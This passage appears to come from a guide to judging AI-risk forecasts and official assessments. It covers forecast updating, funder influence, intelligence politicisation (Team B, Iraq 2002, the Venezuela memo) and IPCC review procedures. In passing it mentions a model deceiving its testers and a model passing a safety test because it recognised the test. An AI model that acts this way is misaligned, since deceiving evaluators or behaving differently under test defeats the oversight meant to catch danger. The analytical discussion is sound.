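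When a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, the forecast should usually fall as time passes without the event. Suppose a certain kind of AI accident has a 2% chance of happening each year. The chance of at least one in the next ten years is 18.3%. After a quiet year, nine years remain and the chance falls to 16.6%. At the start, there is a 98% chance of that reduction and a 2% chance that the accident happens and the forecast rises to 100%, so the average forecast after one year is still 18.3%. Over a run of quiet years, a correct forecast would therefore fall every year.

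Lewis also warns against admiring people because the consensus keeps moving towards them. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90% to each of ten events, and a bolder forecaster gives 99%. Nine of the events happen, and in those cases the crowd's forecast rises towards the bolder forecaster's, so he seems to have been ahead. But his average Brier score is 0.098, slightly worse than the crowd's 0.090, because of the one event that didn't happen. A researcher who says that the field has been moving towards her view of AI danger for years may be overconfident in the same way.

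Carlsmith accepts that predictable changes in a forecast can be rational, and some moderate views of AI risk imply them. Suppose an expert gives advanced AI a 70% chance of arriving by 2050, with a 5% risk of catastrophe if it arrives and none if it doesn't. Her overall estimate of the risk is 3.5%. That estimate will probably rise as the technology gets closer, but only to 5% unless she learns something new about the danger itself. If it reaches 30%, the approach of advanced AI can't be the whole reason.

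The size of a shift is therefore more revealing than its direction, and LEAP's conditional forecasts can be used to estimate how large a shift news about AI progress could justify. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. An expert who starts at the overall median of 2% and becomes certain of rapid progress should move to about 5%. If the panel's median instead rose to 15% and members cited only faster progress, their earlier forecasts would not support that explanation. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians from different questions. The organisers could test the explanation by asking for the conditional forecasts again. If those had also risen, members should be able to name the evidence that changed their view of the danger, such as a model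 deceiving its testers.

### Compare forecasts before and after an event

If a reader suspects a particular influence, the most useful moment is when it changes. An organisation may get a new main funder or director, or a country a new government. The reader can compare the organisation's forecasts before and after the change with those of a control group that didn't experience it:

estimated effect = (change in the affected group) − (change in the control group).

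Suppose a research institute gets a new funder, and its staff's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe rises from 8% to 14%. Over the same period, the average at a similar institute whose funder did not change rises from 7% to 11%. The estimated effect of the new funder is 6 − 4 = 2 points. Without the second institute for comparison, a reader would have attributed all 6 points to the funder. The studies of American forecasters and credit analysts made the same kind of comparison between Democrats and Republicans as the presidency changed hands.

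The main rival explanation is that a new AI model came out at about the same time. The control group removes the model's effect only if the model affected both institutes equally. If the first institute tests AI systems and the second studies economic policy, forecasters at the first may have had more reason to change their minds. Several earlier rounds of forecasts can show whether the two institutes reacted to previous models in the same way.

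Forecasts of next year's score on a programming test can provide another check. A funder who wants alarming conclusions has little reason to care about that score, but a surprising new model would affect forecasts of both the score and catastrophe. If the first institute's staff also raised their forecasts of the score by more than the control group did, the new model becomes the better explanation. If only their estimates of catastrophe changed, there is more reason to suspect the funder's influence, although the staff may have learned something about danger that has nothing to do with programming.

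The groups also have to be large enough. Suppose each institute has 40 people who answered both times, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 10 points. By the formula used earlier to compare employers, the standard error of the estimated effect is about 2.2 points, so an effect of 2 points could not be distinguished from chance. Each group would need about 200 people for an effect that size to reach the usual level of significance. Few organisations that assess AI danger have that many staff, so this method can detect a large shift after a change of funder but will usually miss a modest one.

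Events that could shift forecasts often overlap. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, governments began to discuss regulation at about the same time as the new models and open letters appeared. Every respondent lived through all of these events, so there was no control group. LEAP's surveys are much closer together, but news still comes out while they are open. For example, METR's result for the Mythos model came out three days before the spring 2026 survey closed. The organisers could compare panellists who answered before the result came out with those who answered after, using each person's 2025 answer as a baseline in case late responders differ from early ones.

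The next LEAP survey closed on 10 June. Two days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. If the panel's estimates of catastrophe are higher the next time the institute asks, panellists may have been reacting to the government's alarm or to the models' abilities. To separate the two, the organisers would need forecasts made before the order by people who already knew what the models could do. Staff at outside testing organisations might qualify, if someone had recorded their estimates in time.

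## Look for the signs of political pressure known from intelligence analysis

A government can influence an official assessment more directly than it can a survey, because its officials commission the work, employ the people who do it and decide what to publish. Intelligence services have the longest record of dealing with this problem. Their analysts judge dangers from poor evidence, for leaders who may already have chosen a policy. Governments have since declassified some of their assessments, and officials have leaked emails about others, so outsiders can compare what analysts wrote with what the public heard.

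Politicisation means shaping an assessment to suit what an authority wants to hear or do. The best-known cases are American, and they became known because something went wrong or someone disclosed them. Readers can learn from these cases what pressure looks like, but not how common it is.

### How pressure reaches an assessment

The crudest form of political pressure is an order. Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, describes one in *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026). In Baghdad in March 2005, a general deleted a graph of rising attacks on her laptop an hour before he was due to speak to the president. She printed the altered version. Orders are the easiest form of pressure to recognise and, she thinks, perhaps the rarest.

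Pressure applied through hints is harder to prove. A leader may keep asking the same question, or stop inviting an analyst who gave an unwelcome answer. Analysts who give in can tell themselves they were persuaded. A leader can also leave the analysts alone but ask only questions whose answers will help the leader's case, or publish only the reports that support it.

Promotions and dismissals put pressure on analysts more slowly. If a director dismisses an analyst over an unwelcome finding, the remaining analysts learn that such findings can put their jobs at risk. Analysts can also politicise their own work by slanting it towards a policy they favour, so a leader's complaint of bias may be justified. But Curlee cites the political scientist Richard Betts's observation that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of politicisation when they dislike the other side's conclusions.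 An accusation alone is therefore weak evidence of politicisation.

Joshua Rovner, another political scientist, argues in his book *Fixing the Facts* that political pressure on analysts usually starts when a leader oversells a policy. The leader has staked their credibility on a threat and needs the analysis to match. An outsider can easily find the date of a public commitment and compare it with the date of the assessment. Pressure is more likely when the commitment came first, or when the assessment contradicts a claim the leader has already made.

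### Team B, 1976

In the mid-1970s a growing number of American officials and outside experts thought the official estimates understated the Soviet nuclear threat. They had a case, since estimates in the 1960s had been lower than the number of missiles the Soviet Union went on to deploy. A presidential advisory board proposed that outsiders review the same evidence. According to the encyclopedia article *Team B*, CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the review.

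*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, from the CIA's archive, says the exercise was meant to find out whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening view of Soviet aims than the official one. The organisers picked people already known to hold such a view and set up no team to test a less threatening one.

This design made the team's overall verdict very weak evidence, though its individual arguments could still be good. If such a team would endorse the darker view 95% of the time when that view was right and 85% of the time when it was wrong, a reader who started at even odds should be only about 53% confident in the view after the team endorsed it.

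Team B criticised the official estimates for treating deterrence as an alternative to being able to fight a nuclear war. It called this "a grave and dangerous flaw" in passages of its report reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Raymond Garthoff, a historian of these estimates, later judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. *Team B The Reality Behind the Myth*, a sympathetic account written ten years later, links the episode to a subsequent shift in American strategic thinking away from mutual assured destruction. That shift is poor evidence that Team B was right, for the reason Gregory Lewis gave about forecasters who seem to be ahead of the consensus. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence examined the process in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* and declined to say whose estimates were correct.

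An outsider could have been suspicious without seeing secret documents. Newspapers had reported on the exercise by the end of 1976, and the members' views on the Soviet Union were public.

### The Iraq estimate, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a classified joint estimate of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They wrote it in about three weeks for senators who were about to vote on war. The key judgments, the summary that busy readers rely on, began by stating flatly that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Further down, the analysts conceded they had little specific information about the chemical stockpile.

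The estimate also contained dissents. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not find a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. It and the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium. The bureau also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa highly dubious, but this appeared in an annex far from the key judgments.

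The public got a shorter white paper that left out the admission about the chemical stockpile. The classified text had named the agencies that disagreed about the tubes and given their reasons, but the white paper mentioned only that some specialists disagreed. A careful reader could have asked who disagreed and why. The government released the key judgments in July 2003, after the invasion. Inspectors never found the stockpiles, and in 2004 the Senate intelligence committee concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it.

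People still dispute whether pressure caused the error. The committee, and a presidential commission in 2005, found no evidence that officials had made analysts change their conclusions, although the commission added that the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2018) reviews work by scholars who put more of the blame on policymakers and on politics within the agencies. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American agencies.) One piece of evidence concerns "Curve Ball", the main source for the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. When the only American intelligence official to have met him questioned his credibility, a CIA manager replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said".

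The manager agreed that a warning was owed if the doubts were honest, and he did not order anyone to change a conclusion. But he clearly thought the warning would make no difference. Pressure explains why the public version left out the caveats better than it explains why most analysts believed the weapons existed. Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had some banned weapons, and American analysts had underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and did not want to do so again.

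### The Venezuela memo, 2025

The dispute over Venezuela is easier to follow because the final memo and parts of the officials' emails are public. The dispute was about whether Venezuela's government directed Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. If it did, President Trump would have a stronger legal basis for deporting suspected members under the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The dates below come mainly from CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*.

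| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late January | The White House requests an assessment of the gang from the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for all the agencies |
| 26 February | The council concludes that the government does not control the gang |
| 15 March | Trump invokes the Act and says the gang acts at the government's direction |
| 24 March | Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard, tells the council's acting chair to "rethink" |
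| 3 April | Kent asks for rewriting |
| 7 April | The council's final memo keeps the main conclusion |
| 5 May | ODNI releases a redacted copy after a freedom of information request |
| May | Gabbard dismisses the acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof |

Curlee, who relayed the original request as a White House official, writes that its wording nearly matched the legal test in the Act. As Rovner's theory predicts, the pressure to rewrite came after the president had publicly committed himself.

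CSIS considers an innocent explanation. Officials often ask analysts to revisit old work, and Kent may have wanted them to consider new interviews with detained migrants. But it matters whether an official asks for another look or for a particular answer. In the March email, which Reuters published, Kent described what he thought common sense was, then said he wanted a new assessment that "reflects basic common sense". In April he wanted some rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president), Savage, Barnes and Haberman reported in *The New York Times*. New evidence cannot explain that wording. A spokesperson for Gabbard's office called the newspaper's story false.

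The memo itself is well argued. FactCheck.org's *Intelligence Memo Undercuts Trump’s Immigration Argument* quotes it at length. The analysts pointed out that Venezuelan forces had fought the gang since at least 2016, and that a programme to send its members abroad would have needed money and coordination that they would expect to detect. The memo also includes a partial dissent by the FBI, which thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members to migrate and using them as proxies. The other agencies explained that they gave this less weight because some of the reports came from detainees who might lie to reduce their punishment. An official in Gabbard's office replied that the FBI had better information because it was investigating the gang inside the United States. Readers can weigh the disagreement because the memo gives both positions and the reasons for them.

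The council's finding deserves extra weight because the council reached it against its superiors' wishes. The pressure may do more damage to later assessments than to this one. PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* reports that Gabbard's office said it had dismissed the two officials for opposing Trump but gave no examples. Axios' *Gabbard tightens grip on intel assessments after Venezuela clash* (2025) reports that new layers of approval followed.

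There is some evidence of self-censorship since then. Jim Himes, a senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, says analysts now hesitate to write on controversial subjects, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*, though he has a partisan interest in saying so. Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026) quotes a report in *The Atlantic* that the CIA's annual survey of its analysts found a significant rise in concern about political influence. But the CIA has not published the results, and nobody outside the agency knows how many people answered. The survey was also voluntary, so aggrieved analysts may be overrepresented.

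When analysts are too afraid to write an assessment, outsiders can sometimes notice the gap. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that the CIA stopped co-writing the council's assessments in 2025, which reduced their number, but had resumed work on some by late 2026.

### The standards in Directive 203

After the Iraq estimate and the failure to foresee the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress demanded common standards for analysis. ODNI published them in 2007 as Intelligence Community Directive 203 and revised them in 2015. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. Objectivity includes being alert to the pull of earlier judgments. Political independence rules out analysts' own advocacy as well as their leaders' preferences.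 Analysts must also meet nine standards of "tradecraft", or professional method:

1. Describe the quality and credibility of sources and methods.
2. Express uncertainty and explain its causes.
3. Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments.
4. Analyse alternative explanations or outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the customer.
6. Argue clearly and logically.
7. Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones or agrees with them.
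8. Make accurate judgments, including difficult ones.
9. Use charts and other visual material where they help.

The directive also fixes the meaning of words for probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% |
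| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% |

This scale would be a poor fit for AI catastrophe. It has no term for anything below 1%, so it could not express the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. The ESPAI median of 5% is on the boundary between "remote" and "very unlikely". For a disaster this large, the difference between 1% and 5% could matter a great deal to policy, but an analyst would use the same word for both.

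Analysts must keep probability apart from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. A 50% estimate deserves high confidence when it comes from someone who has tossed the coin thousands of times, but low confidence when it comes from someone who knows nothing about the question. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake "low confidence" for "unlikely".

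An ombuds, an official who hears complaints in confidence, is supposed to protect analysts who report bias or politicisation. Under the 2015 text, the head of ODNI's standards group also did this job. A later amendment made the ombuds a separate senior official with no other post in ODNI and the power to start inquiries. But the ombuds reports to a deputy within ODNI, and Curlee objects that the pressure may come from this chain of command. She wants Congress to give the ombuds the protections of an inspector general and direct access to its oversight committees.

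Leaders can also use the standards against analysts. In February 2026 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, ordered 19 reports retracted or substantially revised. The CIA (2026) said they had failed the tradecraft standards and the test of political independence. Curlee says Ratcliffe gave no evidence that they had. She suggests requiring a written reason for every retraction and preserving the dissents, which would let outsiders tell retractions that correct errors from politically motivated ones.

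### Whether the standards work

Standards are of little use if two people who apply them to the same report reach different verdicts. Marcoci and colleagues tested whether raters agree in two experiments funded by ODNI's own research agency. They used reports on made-up intelligence problems and a scoring guide close to ODNI's, and measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, where values below 0.4 are poor and those above 0.6 are good.

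In the first experiment, 41 postgraduate students scored 27 reports without training, and agreement among three raters was 0.29. In the second, 36 other students practised in small groups for 45 minutes before scoring 13 of the same reports. Agreement rose to 0.61, and the correlation with experienced evaluators' scores also rose from 0.29 to 0.61. But the samples were small and the 95% confidence intervals for agreement overlap widely (−0.33 to 0.65 and −0.10 to 0.89), so the benefit of training is plausible but not established. Even after training, raters disagreed considerably about how well a report described its sources and whether its logic was clear.

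A larger study gave firmer results. Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, trained 15 people and had each of them score the same 64 reports. A single rater's reliability was only 0.37. The average of three raters reached 0.61, and the average of all 15 reached 0.90. This is close to what a standard formula predicts when raters make independent errors. If one rater's reliability is r, the reliability of an average of k raters is

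R = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.37, this gives 0.64 for three raters and 0.90 for 15. One reader's impression is therefore a weak guide to a report's quality, and it helps to have two other people judge the report separately. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share.

Neither study tested whether following the standards makes judgments more accurate. The scoring guide could not show this either, because its "makes accurate judgments" item measures whether a judgment is clear and how far the writer qualifies it, not whether it came true. Some raters complained of "box-ticking", because a report with weak reasoning could earn marks for having the right headings. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that respected insiders set these norms without testing them, and that some may make analysis worse.

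### How accurate accountable analysts are

The best evidence about accuracy comes from a 2014 study in which David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian strategic intelligence reports. The analysts were very well calibrated, and they were also very good at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Senior analysts did this better than junior ones. Few forecasts fell between 40% and 60%, so the analysts had not protected themselves by calling everything a toss-up.

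Their main fault was underconfidence. An underconfident analyst might say 75% for events that happen 90% of the time, and 10% for events that happen 3% of the time. It was worse on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes considerably reduced the underconfidence by adjusting the forecasts afterwards.

Mandel and Tetlock see accountability as a likely cause. An analyst who expects more blame for a confident mistake than credit for a confident success has a reason to hedge. Whether accountability helps also depends on the audience. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people who must justify themselves tend to think more self-critically if they don't know the audience's views, and to move towards those views if they do. Analysts may therefore become more careful when they answer to a sceptical reviewer, but more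 agreeable when they answer to a minister with a declared policy.

The Canadian results show that analysts inside a government can forecast well, so official status alone is no reason to dismiss an assessment. They also suggest that an official body may overstate small risks and understate large ones out of caution, with no political motive. Mandel and Barnes could measure and correct for this caution because they knew how the events had turned out, but nobody can do the same for a forecast of human extinction.

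### What to look for in an assessment of AI

The same signs can help a reader judge any report on AI danger, whether it comes from a company, a charity or a government body. A report that shows none of them may still be wrong, but its errors will be easier to find.

Dissents are the best place to start. A useful report names the people who disagreed, or at least their field and employer, and gives their reasons, as the Venezuela memo did for the FBI. A report that says only "some experts disagree" is as vague about dissent as the 2002 white paper was. Complete agreement on a question as uncertain as AI catastrophe is also suspicious, because experts differ widely when surveyed individually.

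If the authors have published an earlier assessment, the reader can compare its conclusion with the new one. Suppose a government body rates the risk of losing control of AI as "high" one year and "moderate" the next. The authors should say which new test, safeguard or argument changed their minds. If they give no reason, and a minister has promised in the meantime to speed up AI development, political pressure becomes a more plausible explanation. The reader should also check the timing when a rating rises, because a minister who has just announced emergency powers needs an alarming report to justify them.

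Sources need the same scrutiny that the Venezuela analysts gave the detainees. Much of the evidence on advanced models comes from the companies that sell them, so a good report identifies which findings outsiders have checked. It should also separate test results from the inferences drawn from them. "The model refused to help with a weapon in 98% of trials" is a result, while "the model is safe to release" is a judgment that depends on how well the trials represent real use.

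Authors who take alternatives seriously look for other explanations of both reassuring and alarming results. A model that behaved well in a safety test may be safe, or it may have recognised the test. A model that behaved badly may have dangerous tendencies, or the testers may have built a scenario that left it little choice. A commission that asks only how AI could cause a catastrophe, or only why it won't, repeats the design of Team B. The best reports also name future observations that would change their authors' minds, as the council did when it listed weapons transfers to the gang among the signs it was watching for.

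A report should state probability and confidence separately. "A 5% chance, with low confidence because no one has observed such a system" is much more informative than "a low-confidence risk", which could mean that the danger is small or that the authors know little about it. A reader should also compare the summary with the body of the report, and the public version with any fuller one released later. If caveats are missing from the summary or public version, and their removal nearly always suits whoever controls publication, that is stronger evidence of influence than any single cautious or alarming sentence. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lost its caveat about the speed of research in this way.

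## Compare a panel's procedures with the IPCC's

A reader can look for signs of pressure in a finished report, but the panel's rules and records also help, because they show who could have changed the text and when. The usual standard of comparison is the IPCC, which has completed six major assessments since 1990. Hughes, in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*, notes that the IPCC served as a model for the international panel on biodiversity, and that some researchers want a similar body for digital technology.

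The IPCC does no research of its own. Unpaid scientists assess published work, while 195 member governments commission the reports and approve the summaries. Each step keeps out some kinds of influence and lets in others.

### From outline to final draft

Under the IPCC's 2013 procedures, invited experts draft a report's outline at a scoping meeting, and governments then approve it. They approved the outline of the 2021 report on the physical science of climate change in September 2017. Because governments approve the outline before the report is written, they can't easily dismiss an unwelcome finding later as outside the panel's remit. But they can also keep a subject out of the outline, and then no chapter has to cover it.

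Governments and observer organisations nominated authors by October 2017. The following January, the IPCC's Bureau, its elected scientific leaders, chose 31 coordinating lead authors, 167 lead authors and 36 review editors. According to the IPCC, 41% came from developing countries or economies in transition, and 63% were new to the organisation. Under the rules, author teams should reflect the range of scientific views, include several regions and mix newcomers with experienced members. No government can appoint an author by itself, and the newcomers make it harder for a small circle to control every report.

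Selection still favours some groups. Hughes's chapter *The Order of Scientific Assessment* reports that the sixth assessment as a whole received 2,858 nominations from 105 countries, so many member countries supplied none. Staff compared candidates partly by their publications and citations, which favours researchers at prestigious English-speaking universities. In her other report, Hughes adds that the government of a rich country pays for the support staff of each of the three working groups, and a scientist from that country co-chairs the group. Historically, that scientist's institution and research network have dominated the group's report.

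The authors then wrote a first draft and opened it to review by almost anyone who claimed relevant expertise. Open review prevents the organisers from choosing only friendly reviewers. Both experts and governments commented on the second draft, and only governments commented on the final one. By the IPCC's count, the three rounds produced 23,462, 51,387 and 3,158 comments, or 78,007 in total, from 1,891 experts and 47 governments.

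IPCC authors had to answer every review comment in writing and explain each rejection. The IPCC later published the drafts, comments and replies, so an outsider can check whether anyone raised a particular objection and how the authors responded. But there were about 394 comments for each of the 198 lead and coordinating lead authors, all volunteers.

Paul Edwards, one of those authors, describes the work in *Peer Review*, a chapter in a book about the IPCC (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). He says review dramatically improved the first draft, and that some reviewers with no scientific affiliation caught significant errors. But reviewers' names were attached to their comments, so those from senior scientists may have counted for more.

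Authors could also deflect objections to how they had framed an issue. Edwards gives the example of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, which presented burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide as workable on a huge scale. Many reviewers were uneasy about this, but the authors kept the framing, sometimes replying that the IPCC must not prescribe policy. Edwards admits giving the same reply when he worked on the 2021 report.

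Review editors, normally two to four for each chapter, check that authors have taken reviewers' comments seriously. The IPCC created the role in 1999 after a dispute about its second assessment. At a meeting in Madrid in 1995, governments had argued over the statement that the evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". The scientist Ben Santer then added the agreed wording to his chapter, and critics accused the IPCC of corrupting peer review. Edwards calls the charge demonstrably untrue, but the rules had not made clear when review ended. The safeguard depends on the editors' effort. Edwards found one of the three editors assigned to his own chapter exceptionally diligent and the other two less so.

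### Line-by-line approval

Some of the authors also draft a summary for policymakers, typically about 30 pages long. After written comments, governments meet the authors and must agree on every line by consensus. The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, so authors can resist a change that the science doesn't support. But authors may also have to alter a chapter to match the approved summary, and they must list those changes in writing for the governments.

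Approval makes it hard for governments to disown the findings later, and it stops one enthusiastic author from putting a personal theory in the summary. It also gives every government something close to a veto. Suppose 100 governments attend and each has a 1% chance of objecting to a given sentence. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one objection is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A government can object that a sentence is too weak or too strong, so consensus doesn't always favour caution. But when two sides can't agree, qualifying or deleting the claim is often easiest.

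Private interests have also tried to use the approval session. Observers could once speak during it, and in 1995 attendees saw the Global Climate Coalition, an American industry group, working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations in ways that seemed to delay progress. Hughes reports that the IPCC restricted this kind of participation.

In 2016 Katharine Mach and three colleagues systematically compared draft and approved IPCC summaries and found that government review and approval generally made the text longer. Governments were therefore not mainly cutting, but the change in length is a poor guide to which statements they removed. In Berlin in April 2014, governments approving the summary on how to reduce emissions removed figures that grouped countries by income. Such groupings matter in negotiations over who should cut emissions and who should pay. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped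 lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had also deleted nearly three quarters of the summary's draft text on that subject.

The figures deleted from the summary remained in the fuller report, so anyone could compare the two. In this case, governments removed material about responsibility but left intact the evidence that people are warming the climate. Readers of any negotiated report should therefore be most suspicious about missing findings that would cost a member money.

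### Confidence and likelihood

Like American intelligence analysts, IPCC authors distinguish confidence from probability, which the IPCC calls likelihood. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. The main terms for likelihood are as follows.

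| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, unlike those in Directive 203. Something with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and authors should use the most precise term they can support. The same word can also mean different things on the two scales. In Directive 203, "likely" means 55–80%.

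IPCC authors normally state a likelihood only when they have high or very high confidence in the finding. This keeps them from attaching precise probabilities to guesses. But a possible disaster that scientists poorly understand may then get no probability, and a hurried reader may take the missing number as a sign of safety.

Readers also misread the IPCC's probability terms. David Budescu and colleagues tested IPCC sentences on people in 24 countries and reported in 2014 that readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term reduced the misreading.

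### The Himalayan glacier error and the 2010 review

In its 2007 report on the effects of climate change, the IPCC gave a very high likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the same rate. The date came from a report by the campaign group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article. The date was badly wrong, because glaciers that large can't melt so quickly. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in the report. The claim was not in the summary for policymakers, so governments did not debate it line by line.

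The error became widely known in early 2010, soon after someone published private emails between climate scientists. Critics were also accusing the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, of a conflict of interest because his research centre advised companies on reducing emissions. Leclerc notes in *Procedures* that investigators found some of the criticisms from this period unsubstantiated. The United Nations and the IPCC nevertheless asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

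The council found the review process essentially sound, but warned that authors short of time might not give every comment enough attention. It wanted review editors to use their full authority. It also criticised the 2007 report on the effects of climate change for attaching "high confidence" to some statements that were vague or had little supporting evidence.

The IPCC then created an executive committee to act between meetings, revised its guidance on uncertainty and adopted a formal protocol for correcting errors. The protocol covers mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available when they wrote, but not new discoveries or differences of interpretation. Leclerc thinks the protocol may have become too complex to work well, since the IPCC had to draw decision trees to explain it.

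In 2011 the IPCC also adopted its first conflict-of-interest policy, which covers current interests that could significantly impair an expert's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. It treats strong opinions separately, as a bias to manage by choosing authors with different views. An economist who owns shares in an oil company therefore has an interest to declare, but one who has spent 20 years arguing against carbon taxes may not.

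The IPCC's disclosure form has three broad questions, and the answers stay confidential. Leclerc points out that this is unusual for an expert body. The IPCC worries that heavier demands would put off volunteers, but its approach leaves outsiders unable to check how it handled a particular conflict.

### The 2026 review and the dispute over the timetable

The IPCC is supposed to review its principles every five years. For the review due in 2025, Bureau members identified 12 priorities, and IPCC (2026) lists their comments. They disagreed about who has the final say over author selection, and some said it was unclear what happens after an expert declares a conflict of interest. Several wanted declarations before selection, because finding a conflict later disrupts the whole author team. Others feared that early declarations would exclude people because of the industry they worked in, or create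 another barrier for experts from developing countries. One member noted that the rules include no procedure for a meeting that fails to approve a summary.

Governments discussed the list in Bangkok in March 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports that many wanted a short review of a few topics, while India and Saudi Arabia opposed a deadline. Both countries, along with Kenya, objected to a sentence saying that the existing procedures had worked well. Governments made no amendments at the meeting. In the IPCC's *Decisions adopted by the Panel* (2026), they agreed only to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate".

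Governments can also influence an assessment through its timetable. Since 2024 they have argued about whether the next three main reports should all appear before countries finish a formal review of their progress on climate change in 2028. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October was the sixth in a row to end without agreement, and that it also failed to settle the budget. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the countries that want some reports to come later. Saudi Arabia says developing countries need more time to review drafts, which may be a real problem. But a finding has much less effect if it arrives after the decision it was meant to inform, even if its content is unchanged.

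On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but deferred talks on the AR7 timeline to a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

### Evidence of understatement and exaggeration

The glacier error made a danger look closer than it was. Keynyn Brysse and three colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists more often make the opposite mistake, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They thought scientists' respect for restraint and scepticism makes them wary of dramatic results, even those the evidence supports.

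Sea level forecasts are their best example. In 2007 the IPCC projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists did not understand the process well enough to agree on a figure. The report said 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but a reader who saw only the range would have missed the worst cases. Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues later found that the sea had risen by about 3.2 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2011, 60% faster than the 2 millimetres a year in the IPCC's central projections.

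A simple model shows how fear of criticism could produce this kind of caution. Suppose a scientist thinks that sea level is equally likely to rise by any amount between 40 and 100 centimetres. Her median estimate is 70. If she expects twice as much blame for each centimetre of overstatement as for each centimetre of understatement, she minimises her expected blame by publishing the estimate at this point in her range:

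1 ÷ (1 + 2) = one third of the way up, or 60 centimetres.

If she expects twice as much blame for missing a danger, the same calculation gives 80, even though her evidence hasn't changed. A panel may therefore publish low estimates because its members fear looking alarmist, or high ones because they fear being blamed for a disaster.

Brysse and colleagues relied on a limited set of predictions, and temperature forecasts have done better. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues compared 17 model projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the warming that followed. After adjusting for differences between assumed and actual greenhouse gas levels and other influences on the climate, they found that 14 were consistent with observations. Understatement seems most likely where scientists know least about the worst outcomes, as with ice sheets. The IPCC handled this better in 2021, when it projected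 a likely sea-level rise of 28 to 101 centimetres by 2100 across its scenarios but added, with low confidence, that it could not rule out nearly 2 metres if emissions were very high.

Other critics accuse the IPCC of exaggeration. The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency checked the 2007 report's regional findings and found no errors that undermined the main conclusions. But it found that the summaries concentrated on harmful effects without properly explaining why. Someone deciding where to build sea walls may want a list of dangers, but a reader could mistake that list for a balanced account of all the effects.

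Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who studies disaster losses, makes a stronger complaint in The Honest Broker's *IPCC at the Crossroads* (2025). He says the 2021 report cited a study that found rising hurricane damage in the United States after adjusting for growth in wealth, but left out eight studies with contrary results. In the section on tropical cyclones, about 18% of the references were to papers by five of the chapter's authors. He also thinks a small group of modellers has captured the working group on reducing emissions.

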